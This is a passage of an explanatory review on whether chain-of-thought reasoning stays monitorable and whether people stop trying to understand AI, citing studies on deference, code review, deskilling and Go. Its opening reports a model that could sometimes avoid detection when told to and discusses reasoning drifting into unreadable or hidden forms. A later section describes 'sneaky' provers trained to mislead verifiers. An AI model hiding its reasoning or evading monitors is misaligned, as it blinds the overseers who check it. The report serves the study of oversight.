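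The results were not all worse. In two sets of tests, Astra's final answers mentioned such influences more often than Sol's did.

OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. The company stresses that its concern rests largely on such tests, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. This is only partly reassuring, because the reasoning also became less informative under ordinary conditions, and a company that relies on a model's good behaviour needs a way to notice when that behaviour changes.

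### Pressures on readable reasoning

Developers could make a model's written reasoning less useful by rewarding it for how it looks. If a grader prefers reasoning that seems careful and harmless, a model can earn the reward by writing such text without changing how it reaches its answers. Training the final answers to please people may affect the reasoning in the same way, because the same weights usually produce both.

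Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation about showing the reasoning to the public because, although users could report problems, companies might then feel pressure to make it look respectable. They also accept that grading the reasoning could make some models safer, so they do not want developers to preserve readable text in every case. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning, so the decline probably has other causes.

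Rewarding only correct answers gives a model little reason to keep its text readable. Earlier experiments showed that models trained this way can drift away from ordinary English. A penalty on length may also encourage them to skip steps that a person would need. People would notice gibberish, but they might miss familiar words used with private meanings. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary text.

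Models may also need written reasoning less as they improve. When OpenAI prevented Astra from writing any reasoning, Astra could do far more tasks than earlier models. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI does not currently plan to offer Astra in this form, but the same ability could let a model leave out more of its reasoning when it does write.

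Design changes could have the same effect. Astra partly uses "recurrent depth", in which information passes through one block of layers several times before the model writes anything. If a 96-layer model ran 20 of its layers ten times, each pass would contain 276 steps instead of 96. The 1,000-step task would need only four passes, with three fragments of text between them instead of ten.

Companies have good commercial reasons to do this. Kahn reports studies in which such models matched standard ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, replied to critics that the company had limited the method to keep Astra's reasoning readable. He expects monitoring to become harder, but for reasons other than design changes of this kind.

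Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and another of Korbak's co-authors, worries that other companies will go further even if OpenAI does not. He wants an industry standard with detailed technical requirements. One possible requirement is a limit on how many steps a model may take between written fragments, which an inspector could check from the model's design. But a model that learned to do more in each step could comply and still write less.

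### Training models to be easy to check

Developers can also train models to write for a reader. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why this might be necessary. OpenAI researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers to primary-school mathematics problems. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they had on solutions from before this training, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

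The researchers then trained the model, which they called the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when its role was "helpful" and with incorrect ones when its role was "sneaky." The researchers alternated between training the two models, so that the verifier learned from the misleading solutions of earlier rounds.

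In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution multiplied by five both times and got 75. Its arithmetic was correct, so a hurried reader could easily miss the mistake.

By the end of the training, people could check the helpful solutions about as well as those from before it. But the model's accuracy rose only about half as much as it could have with training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% with this training and 80% with training for correctness alone.

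The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had a ten-thousandth, the training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor settings as the cause, but they suspected that a verifier can be too weak. If the same is true of people, this kind of training may stop working once models are sufficiently more capable than people. The training also required problems with known answers, which a researcher looking for new drugs does not have.

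Yegon Kim and Juho Lee tried to make a model's solutions easier to check without making them less accurate. They trained one model to solve problems and another to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier could check it. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time. Their version of the older method, which uses one model for both jobs, reached 22.3%, though they note that it might have done better if the model had been given room to reason before writing. They used small models and did not test whether people could follow the rewritten solutions.

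The translator has to preserve the solver's final answer but not its reasoning, so a clear translation could describe steps the solver never took. Kirchner and colleagues similarly say that legibility lets people check a solution without considering how the model reached it. Their training makes the argument easier to check, as a formal proof does, though far less reliably. It isn't designed to make the text more faithful to the model's reasoning.

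### What a reader may infer

A clear chain of thought lets a reader judge the argument in it. If the model's argument for a drug rests on facts the researcher can look up, and the conclusion follows from them, the argument is good even if the model reached its conclusion in some other way. But if she wants to know why the model chose that drug, or what it would choose next time, she needs evidence that the chain of thought is faithful to how the model reached its conclusion.

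The more often models mention suspicious reasons that affect their answers, the more a reader can conclude when none is mentioned. Suppose an improper influence affects one answer in ten, and the model never mentions it when it played no part. If the model mentions a real influence 70% of the time, finding no mention lowers the chance that the answer was affected from 10% to about 3%. If the rate is 25%, the chance falls only to about 8%. At 2%, the lowest of Anthropic's figures, it stays at almost 10%, so the reader learns almost nothing from the text.

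A reader could be more confident that the written steps show how the model reached its answer if the model fails at the task when it cannot write out its reasoning, and if editing a step changes the answer in the way the edited step implies. Readings of the model's internal activity, such as its J-space, could help if they show the same intermediate ideas as the written steps. However, *Would this change your answer?* found that interpretability tools brought no improvement in its tests on one small reasoning model.

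A model's written reasoning is less likely to show how it reached its answer if the text is very short, if someone trained the model to make the text look good, if a different model wrote it, or if the question is easy enough for the model to answer without writing.

The most direct way to test a chain of thought, like any other explanation, is to see whether it helps people make predictions. Experimenters can change one fact in the question and ask people to predict how the model's answer will change. If the chain of thought shows how the model reached its answer, people who have read it should predict better than people who have seen only the original question and answer.

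## The argument that people will stop trying to understand AI

People might have every tool they need to understand an AI system and still stop using them. Researchers could find a model's parts, and the model could write an accurate account of its reasoning, but neither would help if nobody read the results. Several writers fear that this will happen. Their versions differ, but together they make up an argument with five steps:

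1. AI systems produce results that are more useful than people's own analysis. (This is a claim about what the systems can do.)
2. Explaining those results costs people more effort and brings them less benefit. (The cost is a claim about what people can explain.)
3. People and institutions act on the results without asking for the reasons. (This is a prediction about behaviour.)
4. People lose the skills they would need to question the results, because they no longer practise them. (This is also a prediction about behaviour.)
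5. The interpretability gap widens. (This is a claim about what people can explain, but here it depends on how they have behaved.)

In this argument, a wider gap means the next results take more work to explain, so the cycle keeps itself going. The behaviour in step 3 is deference, which means acting on a system's answer because the system has a good record, without understanding the reasons behind the answer.

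### Why people might stop even if they could understand

Suppose a firm follows an AI system's advice about large orders. The advice is wrong with probability p, and each mistake costs the firm L. An employee can study the system's reasoning at a cost of c, and she catches a share q of the mistakes. On average, this pays only if

p × q × L > c

Suppose an AI system's advice is wrong 10% of the time, each mistake costs the firm £10,000, and an employee who studies the system's reasoning catches half of the mistakes. Studying the reasoning then saves the firm an average of £500 each time. If it costs £200, she should do it. With a better system that is wrong only 1% of the time, she would save an average of £50, so the firm would sensibly tell her to stop, even though the reasoning had become no harder to follow.

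The firm may find it hard to start checking the advice again. After a few years without practice, the employee might catch only a tenth of the mistakes. If the market then changed and the advice was wrong 10% of the time again, she would save the firm an average of £100 per order, less than the £200 each check costs. The firm would have to retrain her before checking was worthwhile, and in the meantime bad advice would cost it an average of £1,000 per order.

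A decision that makes sense for one firm can be wrong for all of them together. If 1,000 firms received the same advice from the better system, one shared study would cost each firm £200 and save it an average of £50,000. But each firm would prefer another to pay for the study.

This calculation counts only the mistakes that people avoid. It leaves out curiosity and the ideas people get from an explanation about what to try next, so people who rely on it probably stop too soon.

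### From reason to authority

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, gave an early version of the argument in The Atlantic's *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018). He credited the printing press with helping reason to replace religious doctrine, and he feared that AI would give people results without explanations. People who merely accepted the results, he thought, could lose the capacity to think that makes them human. He expected this because scientists want to explore what is technically possible and companies want to sell it, which gives both an incentive "to push the limits of discoveries rather than to comprehend them".

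Kissinger wrote that people had played Go partly to learn from it, whereas the program AlphaGo played only to win. He asked whether people could learn its moves now that they had seen them. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess probably did learn something, so human learning does not have to end when programs play better than people.

He returned to the subject with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The New Human Machine World* (2023) quotes their view that highly complex AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding". They also thought that AI and human reason together could discover more than human reason alone.

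Kissinger's last book, *Genesis* (2024), written with Schmidt and the technologist Craig Mundie, focuses more on authority. The Publishers Weekly review quotes their warning that people's inability to understand AI's conclusions might "catalyze a return to a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority". They do not treat this as inevitable. The book's publisher, Hachette, describes it as a course between blind faith and unjustified fear.

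The comparison with premodern authority is only partly right. A medieval congregation could not check what a priest told them about the afterlife, but anyone can check whether an AI system's weather forecasts come true. The danger is that people who see a system make accurate predictions will also trust its advice on questions where they cannot check it. For example, being right about 1,000 protein shapes is very little evidence that a system would give good advice about whether a country should go to war.

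### Intellectual debt

*Intellectual Debt*, an essay the law and technology scholar Jonathan Zittrain first published in 2019, explains how deference builds up. People take on intellectual debt when they use an answer that works before they know why it works. Aspirin dates from 1897, but scientists did not explain how it works until 1995. The leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, lists its mechanism as unknown. Zittrain thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug for lack of a theory, but he worries that machine learning lets people take on intellectual debt in almost every field at once.

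Systems that people use without understanding can fail in unusual cases. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no change, but Google's image system classified it as guacamole. Systems can also go wrong when they interact, and nobody can test every combination because the number grows so quickly. Ten drugs, for example, have 1,013 possible combinations of two or more, and twenty have more than a million.

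Zittrain's example of such an interaction is a used book about fly genetics. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen found that the cheapest copy on Amazon cost $1.7 million. Each day, one seller set its price at 99.83% of a rival's, and the rival set its price at 127.059% of the first seller's. Together, these rules multiplied the price by about 1.27 (0.9983 × 1.27059) every day. At that rate, a $50 book would pass $1.7 million in 44 days. Eisen worked out both rules with simple arithmetic, and anyone could have understood them, but apparently neither seller had looked.

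Zittrain also fears that people will lose the ability to find the explanations they have skipped. Companies own much of the useful data and may be satisfied with answers alone, while research funding can steer university scientists away from theory. As machine learning takes over, people also stop using the human judges who could have checked it. Aspirin was used for a long time before anyone could explain how it worked, and this did little harm partly because science kept training people who might find the explanation. If that training stopped, such gaps in understanding would become permanent.

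He therefore proposes a kind of balance sheet, a record of where people rely on unexplained answers. Researchers would have access to copies of important data sets and algorithms, so that they could first explain the answers that are most dangerous to leave unexplained. This would help with the problem of the 1,000 firms, because once somebody found an explanation, everyone could use it.

Zittrain takes seriously Weinberger's suggestion that parts of nature may have no short theory. He adds that people are about to make the problem larger by building systems that only other AI systems can predict.

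### Losing interest and losing experts

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warned in the journal Science in 2026 that people might "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*.

Horvitz and West also expect explanation to get harder. AI systems now help design other AI systems, in cycles that can be too fast for people to follow. Agents that communicate mainly with each other may drift away from human language. Systems that work with someone for a long time may build a detailed model of that person, including their fears and need to belong.

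They ask people to understand enough to catch risks early, not to understand every parameter. TechRadar reports that they want systems that contribute to their own development to produce explanations people can examine. This would make the systems easier to understand, which would help the firm in the example above. The explanations would do less for someone who had lost interest, since she would not read them even when doing so was clearly worthwhile.

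In *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay on American mathematics, Jun-Yong Park (2026) worries more about institutions. Park describes models that are right so often that an army or a bank cannot do without them, even though nobody there can fully examine their reasoning. Such institutions may become "too intellectually dependent to know what those capabilities are being used for". They might still employ many people, but none who could ask what a model had optimised or what evidence it had left out.

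Park argues that skills disappear when funding is cut, as administrators ask why they should pay people to do mathematics if machines can do it. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. These cuts are weak evidence, because Park also blames federal budget fights, which could have had the same effect without AI. Park's stronger point is that lost skills would be slow to recover. Universities need years to train a mathematician, and recorded lectures cannot replace that training, just as nobody would attempt heart surgery after watching videos of it.

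Another of Park's examples shows how lost skills could widen the interpretability gap. Researchers trained a small network on a kind of clock arithmetic (on a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2) and found that it had learned to treat numbers as rotations. On a clock face, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, a full circle plus 60 degrees, which lands on 2. The researchers could decode the network only because they already knew the mathematics it was using.

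Park also makes a point that counts against the argument. Mathematicians had to simplify and improve an OpenAI model's proof about distances between points before others could build on it, so each new machine-made theorem makes people with their training more valuable. If that is right, explanation becomes more useful as AI improves, and step 2 is half wrong. Universities and governments might still decline to fund explanation.

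### The case for letting go

The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz accepts much of this forecast and welcomes it. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022), a comment for Nature Reviews Physics, he attributes the demand for explanations in human terms to "anthropocentric bias". Astronomers showed that people do not live at the centre of the solar system, and he thinks people should accept that their way of understanding is not special either.

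Schwartz's best evidence comes from the search for top quarks, unstable particles that physicists identify by their decay products. Physicists traditionally look for signs of a particle called the W boson among those products. A neural network trained on simulated collisions does significantly better. Physicists can extract a few familiar quantities from the network, but the network always outperforms those quantities alone. Schwartz argues that this extra performance is the network's whole advantage, so an explanation that leaves it out doesn't show why the network does better. He expects the unexplained part to grow.

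He also rejects Krenn and colleagues' view that a machine that understands something should be able to teach it to a person. Nobody expects to "teach calculus to a cat", and he thinks people may be in the cat's position with future machines. To show how fast machines are catching up, he compares the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses with the 540 billion parameters of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. But we can't infer what one mind can explain to another from the number of connections in each, and people, unlike cats, have notation, computers and colleagues to help them understand.

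Schwartz's own example needs physicists who understand the subject. The network learned from simulations, so somebody has to notice if real collisions differ from simulated ones. He also looks forward to reading AI-written papers as their quality advances beyond his "cognitive horizon", but by then he could not judge their quality by reading them. His case works best for results that people can test in some other way, where he is probably right that insisting on an explanation first would only delay their use.

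### Whether curiosity survives

Weinberger thinks AI's discoveries will probably both galvanise and demoralise people. He hopes people will become as interested in particulars as they have been in universal laws. He chose to describe the hopeful outcome because so many others had described the bad ones, so his essay is not really a forecast.

Horvitz sounded more hopeful two years before his warning with West. In *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024), he wrote that models' abilities were emerging faster than people's understanding of them, and that this had stimulated scientific curiosity.

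Chess players did not give up when computers overtook them, and some people expect mathematicians to do the same. After OpenAI released its hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, an employee who writes as roon urged people not to become the "audience at a magic show". Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, replied that chess supports the opposite conclusion, because the best players learned from the machines and got better but never caught up. He thinks chess survived because people enjoy watching other people play, but that people will want only the results from mathematics.

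One of Romero's readers answered that people will still understand far more about the universe than they ever thought possible. Romero and the reader could both be right. Suppose people understand all of the 100 results in some field today. If the number they understand grows by 5% a year and the number of results grows by 50%, then after ten years they will understand about 163 results out of 5,767, which is more than ever but less than 3% of the total. So the gap can grow very large even if nobody stops trying to understand.

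Curiosity is also easier to satisfy in chess than in AI research. Anyone with a laptop can run a superhuman chess program. Someone who wants to study the inner workings of a leading company's model needs the company's permission and a great deal of computing power, so she may learn little without an institution's support.

### Deference and giving up

People give up on understanding something when they leave that work to nobody. Most people do not know how their medicines work or why a bridge stays up, but they are not accused of giving up, because they rely on others to understand these things. A patient who follows her doctor's advice can ask for the reasons or get a second opinion, and a court can hold the doctor responsible for carelessness.

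There may be no experts to whom people can leave the job of understanding AI. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) notes that opacity in Humphreys's sense is relative to a person, so a drug can be opaque to a patient but clear to a pharmacologist. But according to *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), even an AI system's creators may be unable to work out how its code, data and parameters combine to produce a decision. Someone harmed by the system may then struggle to prove the cause.

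The law could still hold people to account by making a company pay for any harm its system caused, whether or not anyone understood the mistake. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that using an opaque system may be negligent if the user can foresee that its unpredictability is dangerous. But a company can pay compensation without learning how to prevent the next mistake, whereas an engineer who traces a bridge collapse to a bad weld can inspect other bridges for the same fault.

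A record of success also means less if the system keeps changing. A surgeon changes little from week to week, but a company can replace a model overnight, and the new version may read the same scan differently. *Update Opacity* (2026) takes its title from Hatherley's term for cases where users cannot explain such a change well enough to justify relying on the new answer.

Where some specialists understand a system, the comparison with doctors holds for the first three steps of the argument. Doctors know more than their patients, patients would need years to follow all of a doctor's reasoning, and so patients defer. The comparison fails at step 4, because doctors get more practice when patients defer to them but less when they themselves defer to an AI system. Their skills may then fade unless hospitals deliberately keep some doctors working without the system.

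### What each step predicts

Researchers could check the steps separately, because each predicts something different:

1. If AI results are more useful than human analysis, they will beat experts' answers on new cases, and experts who correct them will no longer improve them.
2. If explanation is ceasing to pay, experts will need more hours to explain each result, and their explanations will change fewer decisions. Cheaper interpretability tools or shorter proofs could reverse the first trend.
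3. If people are deferring, they will read explanations less often and miss more planted mistakes as a system's record improves, and organisations will stop requiring reasons. If they do this even where checking would clearly pay, they have lost interest and are not just saving money.
4. If skills are decaying, long-term users will do worse without the system than they did before they had it, and worse than similar people who never used it. Employers and universities will also train fewer people to do the work unaided.
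5. If deference is widening the gap, unexplained results will pile up fastest in the fields where people defer most. If they pile up equally fast everywhere, the gap probably has another cause.

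## Evidence on whether people stop trying to understand

Most of the evidence concerns two steps of this argument, deference and the loss of skills. Researchers would have to compare whole fields over many years to test whether deference widens the interpretability gap, and the studies so far are much smaller.

### Accepting wrong answers

The simplest way to measure deference is to give people an AI assistant that is sometimes wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports experiments that did this with 1,372 people. The participants answered seven short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many say 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10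 and the pair $1.20.

In the main experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others. People consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. People who worked alone got 46% of the problems right, while those who could consult ChatGPT got 71% right when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. Those who could consult it were also more confident than those who worked alone.

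Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 80% figure probably overstates how common it was, because people who worked alone got 54% of the problems wrong, so many of those who followed a wrong answer would have made a mistake anyway. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better guide. People consulted the assistant on 53% of the problems where it was wrong, and it seems to have led them to miss a problem they would have got right in about 27 of every 100 such consultations, assuming they would otherwise have done as well as the people who worked alone. The experiments also recorded people's answers but not how they reached them, so the results can't distinguish someone who read the assistant's reasons and found them convincing from someone who copied the answer.

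People checked the assistant's answers more when they had a reason to, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. In another of the experiments, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for participants who received neither money nor feedback. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so the results don't show which of them mattered.

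### Whether explanations make people check

The assistant gave a short reason with every answer, so these experiments can't show whether explanations help. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, so at least some of them were reading critically.

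Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations sometimes make people check an AI system's answers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), they asked 731 people to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI system. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the system highlighted its proposed route, because following a marked route is much easier than searching the whole maze. The highlighting made little difference on easy mazes. People also relied less on the system's wrong answers when they were offered larger rewards for right ones.

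These results fit the calculation about the firm's orders. An explanation encourages people to check an answer if it makes mistakes easier to find. If it only makes the answer sound better, people may trust the answer more and check it less.

### Reviewing AI-written code

Software companies keep unusually good records of how often people check AI systems' work. A programmer proposes a change to shared code in a pull request, which a colleague traditionally reads before the company merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to double their output within a year by using AI.

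By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. He and colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI, because output also rose for other reasons. In their preferred estimate, AI multiplied output by about 1.46. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

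The changes in these percentages seem to reflect a shortage of reviewers rather than a loss of interest, because the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, people commented on 39, approved 50 without comment and left 11 unreviewed. For the equivalent 310 in the later period, they commented on about 65, approved about 146 without comment and left about 99 unreviewed. Each reviewer therefore commented on about as many pull requests as before, and seems to have done as much careful work. A company can fix a shortage by hiring more reviewers, but hiring would not help if reviewers no longer cared.

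The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed roughly flat, falling from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. The merge rate doesn't show whether reviewers still understood the code, because a reviewer who approves everything without reading it also produces a high merge rate.

Reverts tell us a little more, since somebody has to notice a problem first. Suppose a share d of proposed changes contain a serious fault, reviewers catch a share r of these, and people later notice and undo a share n of the rest. Ignoring the changes that reviewers reject, the revert rate is about

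d × (1 − r) × n

A company could lose most of its understanding of its own code without any change in its revert rate. If 10% of changes have a fault, and reviewers catch half of the faults and people later notice 40% of the rest, the revert rate is 2%. It is still 2% if AI tools halve the number of faults and reviewers catch none. It is also 2% if the faults stay at 10%, reviewers catch only a fifth of them, and people who know the code less well notice only a quarter of the rest. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop, and they note that these rates miss many defects and are weak evidence of how easy the code will be to maintain.

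A company could measure reviewers' understanding directly by picking merged changes at random and asking the reviewer what the program would do if a particular line or input were different. It could also plant harmless faults and count how many the reviewers find.

Similar signs appear outside the company in this study, which was unusually keen on AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may have caused it. Among contributors with the strongest signs of automation, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the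 review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In projects that stayed active throughout, it fell to 40%. Human comments per thousand lines of code also declined.

Studies of open-source software have had mixed results. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review, and those from people with little stake in a project received less scrutiny than those from its core members. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents received more comments than those from people. He et al. also found about 9% more human comments on AI-written pull requests than on comparable ones by the same developers. Comments are a poor measure of understanding, since a reviewer may comment on code that confuses her or silently approve code that is clear.

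### Learning with AI

The best-known experiment on skill tests whether people who use AI fail to gain a new skill, rather than whether they lose one they already had. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a set of tools for writing Python programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other parts of the program run. Then they all took a quiz without AI.

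Anthropic reports that the programmers with AI averaged 50% and those without it averaged 67%. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about one time in 100. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people most need to check AI's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

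Among the programmers who used AI, scores varied with how they used it. Those who had it write all the code scored 39%, and those who repeatedly asked it to fix their errors scored 24%. Those who asked it only about concepts scored 65%, close to the average without AI. Those who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it scored highest, at 86%. InfoQ (2026) describes a stark divide between delegating the code and asking about concepts. But each pattern had only a handful of programmers, who had chosen it themselves, so those who asked good questions may have been better programmers to begin with.

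Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to finish as fast as they could, which probably encouraged copying. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the difference lasted. The assistant, GPT-4o, answered questions in a chat window. Current coding agents do far more of the work, so their users may learn even less. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

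Results from other tasks also suggest that the way people use AI affects how much they learn. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help on request, then alone again. Those who used the help in place of their own reasoning tended to improve less. But participants chose when to ask for help, so those who were already struggling may have asked more often.

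*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, those who showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. There was no such link among users who had qualified for elite contests. One plausible reason is that the elite contests ban AI, so competitors have to be able to work without it. However, the researchers inferred AI use from patterns in users' activity, and elite competitors differ from other users in many other ways.

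In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software engineers reported that when they used AI, they were less likely to break a large problem into smaller parts before writing code, and less likely to step through code line by line. Both habits give practice in breaking things into parts. These reports reflect the engineers' own impressions, and the AI may be breaking the problems down for them.

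Some people set themselves rules so that they keep trying to understand. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior developers, found that most thought they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. One doubted ever becoming as good as someone who grew up without it. But another, with only a year's experience, refused to use any function without understanding the reason for it. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common such rules are. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people hand over less of their thinking to an AI assistant when they get feedback on that thinking, so software could encourage similar habits.

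The existing research would have trouble detecting a skill that fades over ten years, and this gap is hard to close. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that the largest datasets on AI use have millions of observations but don't measure what people learned. The experiments do measure learning, but they have at most about 1,000 participants.

### Doctors who go back to working without AI

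Studies of colonoscopy come closer to testing whether people lose a skill they already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist searches the bowel with a camera for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen during the examination.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI software. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma (a polyp that may become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and 22.4% of 648 after it. The drop is large enough to matter for patients and is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the two groups of patients may have differed, and other things may have changed in the meantime.

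A Norwegian trial found no such drop (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and recorded how often each endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
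|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group did significantly better or worse after having the software than before. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the results for that group are less certain.

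The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both report the change as an odds ratio, which is below 1 if detection got worse. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with a plausible range from 0.53 to 0.89. The estimate for the experienced Norwegian endoscopists was 0.93, with a range from 0.76 to 1.12. A true value of 0.8 fits both ranges and would mean the detection rate fell from 28.3% to about 24%. This comparison is rough because the studies counted slightly different things. The experienced Norwegians may also have lost nothing because they had not come to rely on software that didn't improve their results.

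AI might even help people who are still learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees taught with AI detection software later performed better colonoscopies. The study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists.

Spotting polyps also depends mostly on attention and a trained eye. An endoscopist who misses more polyps may still understand bowel cancer as well as before, so these studies are better evidence about practice than about understanding.

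### Go players after AlphaGo

The main evidence that people keep learning comes from games. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen. If these chances were 49% and 52%, the player's move was three percentage points worse than the program's.

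The quality of Go play had changed little for decades, but it rose clearly after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were better than new moves in the past.

Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found similar gains in 749,190 moves from the years around the public release of a strong Go program. Professionals improved most early in the game, where their moves also became more like the program's. Younger players improved more than older ones.

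The players seem to have done more than memorise the programs' moves. Memorised moves are useful only until the opponent does something unexpected. The essayist Henrik Karlsson, summarising Shin and colleagues' results, wrote that about 40% of the improvement came from moves players could have memorised, and the other 60% from moves that differed from the program's choice but had still become better. Memorisation could still explain gains in the opening, because all games start from the same empty board and players can prepare their first moves at home. The measure also favours imitation, since a program judged the moves.

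So memorisation probably explains some of the improvement but not all of it. Players also made better moves of their own, which suggests they had learned something general, such as which areas of the board matter early on. This could still be a feel for good positions that they couldn't explain. Neither study asked players to give reasons or predict how a small change in a position would affect a plan. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas did face new positions, but that study had only four players.

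In 2023, the strong amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a program based on KataGo, one of the best Go programs, in 14 of 15 games. He and other researchers had trained a second program to find KataGo's weaknesses. It revealed that KataGo often failed to detect when an opponent was slowly surrounding one of its large groups of stones. Pelrine learned to exploit this by studying the second program's games, and he understood the method well enough to use it in new games without a computer's help. Professionals had studied programs like KataGo for years without exposing this weakness so clearly, so even people who study a system closely can miss where it fails.

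The Go player Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and said that even if he became the best player, AI would still be an opponent nobody could defeat. Most professionals continued to play and study, but research on their moves leaves out anyone who gave up.

### How chess players use engines

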